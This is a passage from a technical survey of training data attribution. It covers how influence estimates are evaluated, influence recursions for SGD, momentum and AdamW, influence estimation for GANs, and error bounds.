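| −5, −0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 23.6 |
| −2, −50, −1, 1, 40, 2 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.08 | 35.3 |

The estimates in the top row are the best for cleaning data because they identify the two examples that matter and get their effects exactly right. Yet they have the lowest rank correlations, because they reverse the order of four examples that have almost no effect. Rank correlations give mistakes among negligible examples as much weight as mistakes among important ones, and most examples in a large dataset are negligible.

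The estimates in the bottom row have a Spearman correlation of 0.89 but miss both important examples, so someone who inspected the top of that list would look at the wrong data. The Jaccard index reveals this, but it depends on where the list is cut off, and it penalizes an important example ranked just below the cutoff as much as one ranked far below it.

Every estimate in the middle row is a tenth of the true value, and none of the correlations shows it. Only the error does.

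The parameter error norm is the distance between the true parameter difference and the estimated one. It needs no query vector, so it measures the overall error in an estimate but not the effect of that error on a particular test example. Suppose the true difference is (0.01, 0) and the estimate is (0.01, 0.05). The error is five times as long as the true difference, yet the score for the query vector (1, 0) is correct. If the estimate is (0.01, 0.001), the error is only a tenth as long as the true difference, but the score for the query vector (1, −20) is −0.01 instead of 0.01.

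The norm of the error also needs to be divided by the norm of the true difference. Otherwise, an estimator that always gave zero would look accurate for examples with small effects. Deng and colleagues report the undivided norm, which grows with the learning rate partly because the true effect grows too.

### Hara's test on small datasets

Hara and colleagues tested their estimator on the Adult, newsgroup and MNIST tasks described earlier. For each dataset they drew 200 training examples and 200 validation examples, trained a model and then retrained it without each training example in turn. They repeated this 100 times with new random samples. With three datasets and two kinds of model, the experiment took about 120,000 retraining runs.

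The test used two models, logistic regression, whose loss is convex, and a network with two layers of eight ReLU units, which has about 6,400 parameters when its input is an MNIST image. The query vector was the average gradient on the validation examples. The test compared the estimate with the true linear influence, so it leaves out any error from the linear approximation of the validation loss.

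The table gives the average Kendall's tau and Jaccard index, with the standard deviation across the 100 repeats in parentheses. For the Jaccard index, Hara and colleagues compared the 10 most positive and 10 most negative examples in each list.

| Model | Data | Tau, SGD-influence estimate | Tau, influence function | Jaccard, SGD-influence estimate | Jaccard, influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
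| Logistic regression | Adult | 0.93 (0.02) | 0.85 (0.07) | 0.80 (0.10) | 0.60 (0.17) |
| Logistic regression | Newsgroups | 0.94 (0.05) | 0.82 (0.15) | 0.79 (0.15) | 0.52 (0.19) |
| Logistic regression | MNIST | 0.95 (0.02) | 0.70 (0.15) | 0.83 (0.10) | 0.41 (0.16) |
| Neural network | Adult | 0.75 (0.10) | 0.54 (0.12) | 0.59 (0.16) | 0.32 (0.11) |
| Neural network | Newsgroups | 0.45 (0.12) | 0.37 (0.12) | 0.25 (0.08) | 0.11 (0.07) |
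| Neural network | MNIST | 0.45 (0.12) | 0.27 (0.16) | 0.37 (0.15) | 0.27 (0.12) |

A tau of 0.95 means the estimate puts about 97% of pairs in the right order. A tau of 0.45 means about 73%, where guessing would give 50%. For logistic regression, the Jaccard figures mean the estimate finds about 18 of the 20 most influential examples. For the network trained on newsgroup posts, it finds about 8, while the influence function finds about 4 and a random choice would find 2.

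The SGD-influence estimate did better than the influence function in all six settings, though the comparison is not entirely even because the influence function approximates a different quantity. Even the smallest gap in average tau, 0.45 against 0.37, is unlikely to be due to chance over 100 repeats. But that gap of 0.08 is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.12, so the influence function could easily do better in a single run.

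The drop from logistic regression to the network may be mostly due to the network's non-convex loss, but the training settings differed too. Logistic regression used batches of 5 and a learning rate that fell with the square root of the step number, from 0.1 to about 0.0035 after 800 steps on Adult. The network used batches of 20 and a constant learning rate of 0.1 for only 100 steps. A smaller learning rate makes the linear approximation more accurate, so logistic regression probably had an advantage apart from its convex loss.

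Tau also varied more between repeats for the networks, with a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.12, compared with 0.02 to 0.05 for logistic regression. A single run is therefore a less reliable measure of the estimator's accuracy on a network.

### Wang's test of data value embeddings

Wang and colleagues tested a larger network, with 128 hidden units and about 100,000 parameters, on 10% of MNIST. They trained it with plain SGD at a learning rate of 0.01, then chose 100 images at random and retrained without each one in turn. They used full gradients rather than randomly projected ones.

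One test removed the image only from the last epoch. The other removed it from every epoch and estimated the effect by adding up the image's embeddings. After 3 epochs, the embeddings had a high Spearman correlation with retraining in both tests, while influence functions had a very weak one. The pattern was the same after 10 epochs, when the model was closer to convergence and influence functions might have been expected to improve. An influence function gives an image the same score for both kinds of removal, so it could match both sets of results only if they ranked the images the same way.

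Wang and colleagues repeated the 10-epoch test on a small convolutional network. The Spearman correlation was 0.818 for removal from the last epoch and 0.682 for removal from every epoch. With only 100 images, sampling error alone gives ranges of roughly 0.74 to 0.88 and 0.56 to 0.78, respectively. A lower correlation is expected for removal from every epoch because adding up separate deletions introduces an error, which Shi's correction reduces.

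Removing an example from the last epoch is an easy test because the linear approximation has to hold for at most one epoch, and by then the model has already trained for nine. For language models, a more relevant test is removing an example that appears early in the only epoch.

### A harder test of the same method

Deng and colleagues ran a test closer to that case. One of them, Jiachen Wang, is also the first author of the data value embedding paper, so this is not an independent check, though its results are much less favorable. They trained a small fully connected network and a convolutional network on 4,992 MNIST images for one epoch of 78 steps, and removed 200 randomly chosen images one at a time. They computed a Spearman correlation for each of 500 validation images and averaged the correlations.

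With plain SGD and a learning rate of 0.01, the average correlation was 0.349 for the fully connected network and 0.389 for the convolutional one. Wang's convolutional network, which had a similar design and the same learning rate, had a correlation about twice as high. Deng's correlations were probably lower because the networks started from random parameters and examples were removed throughout the run, including the early steps, when the parameters change fastest. Deng's convolutional test also used only a random subset of the parameters, which would lower its correlation. At the same learning rate, this SGD-based estimate did even worse when the optimizer was AdamW.

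The correlations were higher at lower learning rates, up to 0.969 for the fully connected network at a learning rate of 0.000001. But 78 steps at that rate move each parameter by less than a ten-thousandth of its average gradient, so the model has barely changed. A high correlation at that rate shows that the code and the formula are right, but it is little evidence of how accurate the estimates are for a model that has learned something. The convolutional network's correlation peaked at 0.808 with a learning rate of 0.001, then stayed near 0.6 at lower rates. Its estimates may have been less accurate because they used only some of the parameters.

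### Removing groups of examples

Retraining once per example takes too much compute for most language models, so recent benchmarks remove many examples at once. Researchers retrain the model on many random subsets of the training data and predict the result for each subset by adding up the influence scores of the examples in it. The usual measure, the linear datamodeling score, is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual results across subsets, averaged over test examples. The evaluation in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) used 100 subsets for each dataset.

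Each retraining provides information about every example, and the effects are larger and easier to measure than those of single removals. But the measure tests sums of scores, so errors in individual scores can cancel out. It also assumes that the effect of removing a group is close to the sum of the separate effects. Wang and colleagues warn that their estimates may become less accurate when summed over a large set of data, because the first-order approximation suits small changes.

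*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) points out that one badly wrong score can spoil the result of a test on subsets. If one example's score is a thousand times too large, the predicted order of the subsets depends almost entirely on which of them contain that example. In a test of 200 single removals, the same mistake would lower Kendall's tau by at most 0.02, because it affects only 199 of the 19,900 pairs.

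Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used this measure in *Bergson*, a software library from the research group EleutherAI, to compare four methods that other teams had developed. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times and averaged the correlations over 50 test examples. The table gives 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | How it works | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
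| MAGIC | Exact derivative through the whole run | 0.983 ± 0.005 | 0.979 ± 0.006 |
| SOURCE | Average gradients and curvature over segments of the run | 0.387 ± 0.039 | 0.431 ± 0.048 |
| EK-FAC | Influence function with an approximate Hessian | 0.257 ± 0.015 | 0.295 ± 0.016 |
| TrackStar | Influence function with compressed gradients | 0.184 ± 0.015 | 0.206 ± 0.015 |

The comparison includes neither Hara's algorithm nor data value embeddings. The MAGIC result is still relevant because, for a run trained with plain SGD, the exact derivative equals Hara's sum. The result suggests that the first-order approximation can be very accurate for fine-tuning when the calculation follows the optimizer used in training and keeps the full curvature. SOURCE is much less accurate, which suggests that much of MAGIC's accuracy comes from details that methods using less computation average out.

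The MAGIC figure is also supported by a similar one from Ilyas and Engstrom, who developed the method. Quirke and colleagues matched the original settings where they could, but they had to choose their own batch size and the small constant inside Adam's square root. They describe the constant as a sensitive setting, so a less favorable value might give a worse result.

MAGIC was also tested on a model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 130 million tokens by training only small added matrices. Removing the 10% of tokens with the most influence on a set of multiple-choice biosecurity questions and retraining raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, against 0.003 for removing a random 10%. This shows the scores contain a lot of information, but a much rougher method might also beat random removal. A stricter test would also remove the top 10% according to a method that needs less computation.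 It could also remove the examples with scores closest to zero, a control that *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* describes.

### Scores from one seed and effects in another

Hara's 100 repeats and Deng's 10 independent runs per setting each used newly computed scores. They show how consistently the method works on new runs, but not whether scores from one run predict the effects of removal in another.

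Even a perfect estimate can fail that test. In the earlier run with two identical 4s, the late copy had twice the effect of the early one. If a second run swaps the two copies, their effects swap too, so the correct ranking from the first run is wrong for the second.

To measure how much these effects depend on the random seed in a real model, a researcher can retrain without the same examples under two seeds and correlate the two sets of effects. If the correlation is 0.3, even the exact effects from one run predict those from the other only that well, so a better way of estimating the first run's effects won't improve on it. Averaging the scores over several runs can help, because it cancels some of what is specific to each run.

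*LoRIF* averages in this way. It averages each method's scores over all 50 models trained on the full data, and averages the measured effects over the same 50 seeds. For each of 487 blocks of validation text, it then correlates the two averages across the 50 removed examples. Someone who plans to delete data and train a new model should measure the effects on seeds that were not used to compute the scores.

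## Matching the estimate to the optimizer: momentum, AdamW and alternating updates

The propagation factor $I-\eta_tH_t$ describes plain SGD. Most developers of large models use AdamW, and SGD with momentum is common for image classifiers. Both optimizers carry information about past gradients from one step to the next. Removing an example changes this information as well as the parameters, and both changes affect later updates. An estimate that tracks only the change in parameters therefore misses part of the effect.

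### Momentum as a second state

SGD with momentum keeps a vector called the velocity, $b_t$. Each step shrinks the velocity by a factor $\beta$, adds the new batch gradient $g_t$ and moves the parameters along the result:

$$b_t=\beta b_{t-1}+g_t,\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_tb_t$$

A gradient therefore keeps moving the parameters after its own step. If we add momentum with $\beta=0.5$ to the three-step run on the examples 1, 2 and 4, with a learning rate of 0.1, the parameter goes from 0 to 0.1, then 0.34, then 0.826. The table compares the true effect of removing each example with the estimate from the plain SGD formula.

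| Example | Gradient | True change in the final parameter | Plain SGD formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first) | −1 | −0.146 | −0.081 |
| 2 (second) | −1.9 | −0.266 | −0.171 |
| 4 (last) | −3.66 | −0.366 | −0.366 |

The formula is right for the last example, 36% too small for the second and 45% too small for the first. The bias depends on when an example is used, so it can change how examples rank. With $\beta=0.9$ and no curvature, an example used ten steps before the end moves the final parameters 6.9 times as far as its initial update did, while an example used at the last step contributes only its initial update.

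The remedy is to track a gap in the velocity, $\gamma_t$, next to the parameter gap $\delta_t$. After the step that used $z_j$, the two gaps follow

$$\begin{pmatrix}\delta_{t+1}\\ \gamma_t\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}I-\eta_tH_t & -\eta_t\beta I\\ H_t & \beta I\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\delta_t\\ \gamma_{t-1}\end{pmatrix}$$

Removing $z_j$ starts the velocity gap at $-g_j$ and the parameter gap at $\eta_sg_j$, where $g_j$ is the gradient of $z_j$ divided by the batch size. In the example, these are 1 and −0.1. Over the next two steps, the velocity gap becomes 0.4 and then 0.06, and the parameter gap becomes −0.14 and then −0.146, which matches retraining exactly. Chen and colleagues wrote this recursion for HYDRA, with an extra term for weight decay, before dropping the Hessian from it.

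The larger matrix is not symmetric, so the backward pass has to use its transpose. In practice this takes one more vector, $w$, which starts at zero. At each step, going backward, the program

1. computes $q=\eta_tu+w$;
2. adds $\langle q,g_j\rangle$ to the score of each example in the batch;
3. replaces $u$ with $u-H_tq$ and $w$ with $\beta q$.

This loop reduces to Hara's when $\beta=0$. Like Hara's, it needs only one Hessian-vector product per step, and in the example it produces the three true values in the table.

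Some optimizers, including Adam, multiply the new gradient by $1-\beta$ before adding it to the velocity, while others add it unscaled. The momentum formula that Deng and colleagues give as a special case of their own also uses the $1-\beta$ factor. At $\beta=0.9$ the two conventions differ by a factor of ten in update size, so the replay has to use the same one as training.

### Why AdamW is harder

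AdamW keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2$$

Both start at zero, so AdamW divides them by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$ to get corrected averages $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$. It then updates each parameter separately:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_t\Bigl(\frac{\hat m_t}{c+\sqrt{\hat v_t}}+\lambda\theta_t\Bigr)$$

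Here $\lambda$ is the weight decay and $c$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ changes which examples have the most influence. Suppose $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ is 0.001 for one parameter and 1 for another, and the query vector is (1, 1). One training example has the gradient (0.001, 0) and a second has (0, 0.1). The SGD formula gives the second example 100 times the influence of the first. If we hold the denominators fixed, AdamW divides the first gradient by 0.001 and the second by 1, so the first example has ten times the influence of the second.

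However, removing an example also changes the average of squared gradients, and therefore the denominators. At the first step of training, $\hat m$ equals the gradient and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ equals its absolute value, so each parameter moves by almost exactly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. If the batch gradient for some parameter is 0.5, of which 0.1 comes from $z_j$, then removing $z_j$ reduces the gradient to 0.4, but the parameter moves almost exactly as far. After this step, the two runs have almost the same value for that parameter but different averages.

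Suppose the second batch gives a gradient of 0.3 in both runs, with $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.95$. The second step lowers the parameter by 0.963 times the learning rate in the recorded run and by 0.986 times in the counterfactual run. Removing an example that pushed the parameter down leaves it slightly lower, because the denominator shrank by more than the numerator. The SGD formula predicts that the parameter ends up higher by 0.1 times the learning rate, so it gets the sign wrong.

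### Deriving AdamW-influence

In plain SGD, deleting a gradient from a step has the same effect as shifting the parameters right after that step. This isn't true under AdamW, because deleting a gradient also changes the optimizer's moving averages. Deng and colleagues therefore replace the batch gradient at step $s$ with $g_s-\alpha g_j$, so that $\alpha=0$ is the recorded run and $\alpha=1$ removes the example. They then differentiate everything that follows with respect to $\alpha$ at $\alpha=0$.

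Let $\delta_t$, $\mu_t$ and $\nu_t$ be the resulting changes in the parameters, in $m_t$ and in $v_t$. At step $s$ the parameters are still the same in both runs, and the averages change by

$$\mu_s=-(1-\beta_1)\,g_j,\qquad \nu_s=-2(1-\beta_2)\,g_s\odot g_j$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The factor $2g_s$ is the derivative of the square. At every later step the batch is the same in both runs, so the gradient changes only because the parameters have, by about $H_t\delta_t$. The averages then change by

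$$\mu_t=\beta_1\mu_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)H_t\delta_t,\qquad \nu_t=\beta_2\nu_{t-1}+2(1-\beta_2)\,g_t\odot H_t\delta_t$$

and the parameters by

$$\delta_{t+1}=(1-\eta_t\lambda)\delta_t-\eta_t(D_t\mu_t-S_t\nu_t)$$

$D_t$ and $S_t$ are diagonal matrices obtained by differentiating the fraction in the update. An entry of $D_t$ is $1/(\sqrt{\hat v_t}+c)$, the effect of the numerator, and an entry of $S_t$ is $\hat m_t/\bigl(2\sqrt{\hat v_t}(\sqrt{\hat v_t}+c)^2\bigr)$, the effect of the denominator. Each entry also includes the matching bias correction. In the two-step example, the formula gives an extra movement of 0.024 times the learning rate, compared with a true value of 0.023.

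The three changes form one long vector, and each step multiplies it by a matrix $A_t$, which plays the part of the propagation factor. Deng and colleagues split it into two pieces, $A_t=M_t+R_tH_tP$, where

$$M_t=\begin{pmatrix}(1-\eta_t\lambda)I & -\eta_t\beta_1D_t & \eta_t\beta_2S_t\\ 0&\beta_1I&0\\ 0&0&\beta_2I\end{pmatrix},\qquad R_t=\begin{pmatrix}-\eta_t(1-\beta_1)D_t+2\eta_t(1-\beta_2)S_tG_t\\ (1-\beta_1)I\\ 2(1-\beta_2)G_t\end{pmatrix}$$

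$G_t$ is a diagonal matrix with the batch gradient on its diagonal, and $P=(I\;\,0\;\,0)$ picks out the parameter part. $M_t$ contains the weight decay and the decay of the old averages, and it needs no Hessian. The other term describes how a parameter gap changes the new gradient, which then enters both averages and the update. Setting $\beta_1=\beta_2=\lambda=0$, $D_t=I$ and $S_t=0$ recovers $I-\eta_tH_t$.

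As in the data value embeddings of Wang and colleagues, one matrix can summarize all later training. Let $W_t$ turn a change in the three-part state just before step $t$ into the change in the final parameters. It starts as $W_T=(I\;\,0\;\,0)$, and the sweep goes backward:

$$W_t=W_{t+1}M_t+\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i\in S_t}\bigl(W_{t+1}R_t\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta_t)\bigr)\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta_t)^\top P$$

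The sum is the Hessian term, with $H_t$ replaced by the outer products of the batch's gradients. The estimate for $z_j$ is $W_{s+1}$ times the example's starting vector $(\delta_{s+1},\mu_s,\nu_s)$, and the inner product of this estimate with a test gradient gives the estimated change in test loss.

The paper's pseudocode is a better basis for an implementation than its printed formula for $\delta_{s+1}$, which omits the factors $1-\beta_1$ and $1-\beta_2$ that the pseudocode includes. One line of the derivation also multiplies the step matrices in the wrong order, but the resulting recurrence is correct.

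### What the extra states cost

$W_t$ has three columns for every column of the SGD version, so it takes three times the working memory and about three times the arithmetic per step. The small fully connected network in Deng's tests has about 13,000 parameters, for which the SGD matrix takes roughly 0.7 GB in 32-bit numbers and the AdamW matrix 2 GB. The record of the run already holds one gradient per example in the batch at each step, and AdamW adds two vectors for the averages, about 3% more at a batch size of 64. The final vector stored for each example is the same size as with SGD.

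A user with a single query can avoid the large matrix by using Hara's backward pass. With AdamW, the pass tracks three vectors instead of one, but it still takes only one Hessian-vector product per step and doesn't need the outer-product approximation. It still requires a separate pass for every query.

Handling many queries on a large model requires compressing the gradients, but the random projection that Wang and colleagues used for this does not work with AdamW. It mixes the entries of a gradient, whereas AdamW divides each entry by its own denominator. If the two denominators are 0.001 and 1, the gradients (2, 0) and (0, 2) both sum to 2 before the division, but to 2,000 and 2 after it. A program that kept only the sum from before the division could not tell which of the two results was correct.

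Deng and colleagues use random masking instead. They choose a random set of parameters before the calculation starts, keep only those entries of every gradient and average, and run the same algorithm on them. Each remaining parameter keeps its own denominator, so the division stays exact, but the method misses every effect that passes through the other parameters. For language models the retained set is tiny and the scores depend heavily on which parameters it contains, so they average the scores over 10 masks, which requires running the whole backward sweep 10 times.

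### How much matching the optimizer helps

Deng and colleagues trained four models with AdamW, then retrained them, removing one example from one step each time. They compared the results with the scores from AdamW-influence and with those from Wang and colleagues' SGD-based recursion, applied to the same AdamW run.

The MNIST tests use the two networks and the procedure described earlier. The researchers continued GPT-2's pretraining for three epochs on passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They trained Llama 3.2-1B, a Meta model with about a billion parameters, for one epoch on 512 instruction-following examples from the Alpaca dataset and measured its test loss on dialogue summarization. For both language models, they removed only 50 randomly chosen examples. The table gives Spearman correlations, averaged over the test examples and over 10 runs for MNIST or 5 for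 the language models. The GPT-2 rows are for 512 passages of 128 tokens.

| Model and data | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-based estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| | 0.0001 | 0.294 | 0.242 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| | 0.0001 | 0.511 | 0.122 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.791 | 0.526 |
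| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| | 0.00005 | 0.825 | 0.432 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| | 0.000002 | 0.342 | 0.197 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.665 | 0.330 |

AdamW-influence did better in all 12 rows, and for GPT-2 it roughly doubled the correlation. The paper highlights an improvement of 10% to over 300%, but percentages are not very informative when the baseline is close to zero. The largest, 500%, is a rise from 0.015 to 0.090 for the convolutional network, and both correlations are too low for the rankings to be useful. The remaining error depends mainly on the learning rate and the length of the run. With 1,024 passages of 256 tokens and a learning rate of 0.0001, the GPT-2 correlations were 0.327 and 0.158.

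In the plain SGD runs described earlier, the SGD-based estimate did better than AdamW-influence in all 10 settings. At a learning rate of 0.001, its correlation was 0.707 on the fully connected network and 0.808 on the convolutional one, compared with 0.047 and 0.036 for AdamW-influence. So the AdamW formula isn't a better approximation in general, and applying either formula to the wrong kind of run can produce a ranking close to random.

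It is less clear when matching the optimizer matters most. Deng and colleagues found that the AdamW formula removes a larger share of the SGD-based estimate's error at lower learning rates and toward the end of training. They conclude that matching is most important for low learning rates and short runs. Elsewhere they write that the improvement is especially large at high learning rates, which is true of the percentage improvements for the MNIST networks. The absolute gain in correlation follows neither pattern consistently. For the convolutional network it peaks at a learning rate of 0.0001, and for GPT-2 it barely changes.

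The language-model results rest on small samples. For a single test passage, a correlation of 0.73 measured on 50 examples has a sampling range of roughly 0.57 to 0.84. Averaging over 256 passages narrows this range, but by less than 256 independent measurements would, because every passage uses the same 50 removed examples. The comparison between the formulas is more reliable than either score alone, since both formulas scored the same examples, and the gap of 0.36 for GPT-2 is unlikely to be due to chance. At the highest Llama learning rate, the gap is only 0.12 and the error bar on the better score is 0.047, so the evidence for a difference is weaker, and even the better formula ranks the examples fairly poorly.

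The Llama test used 512 examples in batches of 8, so an epoch has 64 steps, but the schedule increases the learning rate over the first 100 steps. If these settings are reported correctly, the run never got past 64% of the learning rate in the table. Training also capped the size of the gradient at 1, which the derivation doesn't account for. When the cap takes effect, removing an example changes how much the optimizer scales down the rest of the batch, so part of the mismatch may remain.

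Both formulas in this comparison replace the Hessian with outer products, and every setting except the small fully connected network uses masks, so a matched estimate can probably do better than the table shows. MAGIC's much higher correlation on GPT-2 also suggests this, although that test removed groups of examples.

### Two networks trained against each other

The same approach works when training involves more than one model. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell those images from real ones. Only the discriminator trains on the real images. Removing a real image changes the discriminator directly and later changes the generator, which learns from the discriminator's outputs.

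Terashita, Ohashi and colleagues (2021), in *Influence Estimation for Generative Adversarial Networks*, put both sets of parameters in one vector and follow the gap in the whole vector. The two networks minimize different losses, so the matrix that multiplies the gap is not a Hessian. It is the Jacobian $J_t$ of the two gradients, the matrix of their derivatives with respect to all the parameters, and the propagation factor becomes $I-B_tJ_t$, where the diagonal matrix $B_t$ contains the two learning rates. For the generator's part this gives

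$$\delta^G_{t+1}\approx(I-\eta_GJ^{GG}_t)\,\delta^G_t-\eta_GJ^{GD}_t\,\delta^D_t$$

The block $J^{GD}_t$ describes how the generator's gradient changes with the discriminator's parameters. Removing an image can affect the generator only through this block. The paper prints a plus sign before the last term in one place, which contradicts its general formula. The conference slides of Terashita and colleagues have the correct minus sign.

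A toy GAN shows the effect. The generator always outputs its single parameter $G$, and the discriminator gives an input $x$ the score $Dx$. The discriminator's gradient is $G-x$ and the generator's is $-D$. Both parameters start at 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, and the real examples are 1, 2 and 4. If both parameters update simultaneously, the recorded run ends at $G=0.04$ and $D=0.699$. Without the first example, it ends at $G=0.02$ and $D=0.6$. The recursion starts with a gap of 0 in $G$ and −0.1 in $D$. After two more steps it gives −0.02 and −0.099, which exactly match the differences between the two runs. With the misprinted sign, the first change in $G$ would be +0.01 instead of −0.01.

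The method of Terashita and colleagues covers only such simultaneous updates. Many GANs update the networks in turn, so the generator learns from the discriminator that was just updated in the same step. If the toy GAN updates the discriminator first, the true change in $G$ is −0.0296, and the simultaneous formula would underestimate the size of this change by about a third. Treating each half of the step as a separate update, with its own propagation factor, gives the right answer.

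The backward pass is otherwise the same, but the program also has to save the random inputs that the generator used at each step. The query vector changes because a GAN's loss depends on how good the discriminator is, which makes it a poor measure of the images the GAN produces. Terashita and colleagues instead use the gradient of a standard quality measure with respect to the generator's parameters. One such measure, the inception score, uses a classifier and is higher when each image clearly belongs to one class and the images cover many classes. Another, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares the classifier's features for generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike.

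The estimates were tested on one GAN trained on points from a two-dimensional normal distribution and another trained on 10,000 MNIST images for 50 epochs. In each test, 200 random examples were removed one at a time, and the experiment was repeated 10 times. The removal and the backward pass covered only the last few epochs in some tests and more in others, and accuracy fell as they covered more. The estimated rankings were still significantly better than random in every case, but when all 50 epochs were covered, the overlap between the estimated and true top examples for the inception score was no better than chance.

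They also removed the images scored as most harmful and reran the last epoch. Removing 25,000 of 50,000 MNIST images, chosen by their estimated effect on FID, lowered FID by 0.38 on average over 15 seeds. Removing the same number at random lowered it by 0.01, and choosing images by inception score lowered it by 0.36. The standard deviation across seeds was about as large as the average improvement, and FID got slightly worse in one of the runs they show in detail.

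The harmful images tended to be of the kinds the generator was already producing too often. In one run it generated too many 1s, and many of the images with harmful scores were 1s; with another seed, many were 7s. Removing them made the output more varied but not visibly sharper. The scores therefore reflect an imbalance in one trained generator, and using them to clean the dataset for a new run could remove images that have nothing wrong with them.

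The backward pass has to store or recompute the parameters of both networks at every step. To avoid this, *Data Cleansing for GANs* (Terashita, Ohashi and Hara, 2025) adds a second estimator that needs only the final parameters. It repeatedly applies the final propagation factor to the example's scaled gradient at those parameters and adds up the results. The sum approximates how far the balance point of the two networks would move. The derivation requires training to settle near that point, which GANs often fail to do. In the toy GAN, each simultaneous step multiplies the parameters' distance from the balance point by 1.005, so they spiral slowly outward and the estimator's sum never converges.

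Neither GAN paper covers Adam, which many GANs use, and the 2021 paper lists it as future work. In principle, the two extensions could be combined by tracking the parameters and two running averages for each network, but the result would include the approximations of both.

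## How the error grows with learning rate and run length

Matching the optimizer removes one source of error. Most of the remaining error comes from the linear approximation of each later update, and this error can shrink or grow as training continues.

### The exact error recursion

Let $\delta_t$ be the true gap between the counterfactual and recorded parameters, and $\hat\delta_t$ the estimated gap. For plain SGD and an example removed from a single step, the true gap follows

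$$\delta_{t+1}=(I-\eta_t\bar H_t)\,\delta_t$$

where $\bar H_t$ is the average of the step Hessian along the straight line between the two runs' parameters. The estimate uses $H_t$, the Hessian at the recorded end of that line. Subtracting the two gives a recursion for the error, $e_t=\delta_t-\hat\delta_t$:

$$e_{t+1}=(I-\eta_tH_t)\,e_t+\eta_t(H_t-\bar H_t)\,\delta_t$$

Hara and colleagues derive the same recursion using the Hessian at a single point on the line instead of the average Hessian along it. Such a point always exists for a model with one parameter, but it may not exist for a model with several. The average always works and leads to the same bounds.

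The error is zero right after the step that used the example. Every later step multiplies the existing error by the propagation factor and adds a new error from the mismatch in curvature. In the earlier run whose last loss was $\tfrac14\theta^4$, the last step added an error of about −0.00063. Two more steps with a curvature of 1 would shrink it to −0.00051, while two with a curvature of −5 would enlarge it to −0.00142.

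If the Hessian changes at a rate of at most $L$ as the parameters move, each step adds an error of at most $\tfrac12\eta_tL\|\delta_t\|^2$. Doubling the batch size at the same learning rate halves an example's initial gap, so the error should fall to about a quarter of its size, and the error relative to the effect should fall by about half.

### When the gap grows

A step multiplies the gap by $1-\eta_t\lambda$ along a direction with curvature $\lambda$, so the gap grows if $\lambda$ is negative or greater than $2/\eta_t$. At a learning rate of 0.1, $2/\eta_t$ is 20. A curvature of 21 gives a factor of −1.1, so the gap changes sign and grows by 10% at every step. SGD itself is unstable along such a direction, and the training loss often jumps around.

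Negative curvature is common in neural networks. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, report a most negative curvature of about −5 in their experiments with ResNet, an image-recognition network. At a learning rate of 0.01, a gap along the direction with that curvature would grow by 5% per step, or about 130-fold in 100 steps. Real growth is usually slower because the direction of negative curvature changes during training.

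The estimate becomes inaccurate when the gap between the two runs is so wide that the curvature differs between them. If the curvature were the same everywhere, the estimate would grow along with the true gap and stay exact.

Suppose a model has one parameter θ, the loss $\tfrac14\theta^4-\tfrac12\theta^2$, and a learning rate of 0.1. The loss has minima at −1 and 1 and negative curvature around 0. One training example leaves θ at 0.02, and without that example θ would be at −0.01.

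| Later steps | Recorded parameter | Counterfactual parameter | True gap | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | −0.010 | −0.030 | −0.030 |
| 20 | 0.134 | −0.067 | −0.201 | −0.197 |
| 40 | 0.687 | −0.417 | −1.104 | −0.582 |
| 60 | 0.993 | −0.965 | −1.958 | −0.025 |

After 20 steps the estimate is within 2% of the true gap, and after 40 it is about half the true gap. By step 60 the two runs are close to different minima, and the estimate is almost zero because the positive curvature near the recorded run's minimum shrinks any small gap.

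The backward pass does not reveal this failure. Its vector starts with size 1 at step 60 and never gets larger on the way back, even though the estimated gap grows to 20 times its original size during those steps. A forward pass for the same example would show the growth.

### What the proofs guarantee

Hara and colleagues prove one bound for strongly convex losses. They assume that the curvature of every example's loss lies between two positive numbers, $\lambda$ and $\Lambda$, and that no learning rate exceeds $1/\Lambda$. For an example used at step $s$, let

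$$h(a)=\frac{\eta_s}{|S_s|}\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(1-\eta_ta)\,\|\nabla\ell(z_j;\theta_s)\|$$

This is the length the gap would have at the end of training if the curvature were $a$ in every direction. Their Theorem 5 is

$$\|e_T\|\le\sqrt{2\bigl(h(\lambda)^2+h(\Lambda)^2\bigr)}$$

A lemma in the same paper shows that the true and estimated gaps both have lengths between $h(\Lambda)$ and $h(\lambda)$, so the triangle inequality alone limits the error to $2h(\lambda)$. The theorem's bound lies between $1.41\,h(\lambda)$ and $2h(\lambda)$, which improves on that by at most 29%. An estimator that always returned zero would have an error of at most $h(\lambda)$, a smaller bound than either.

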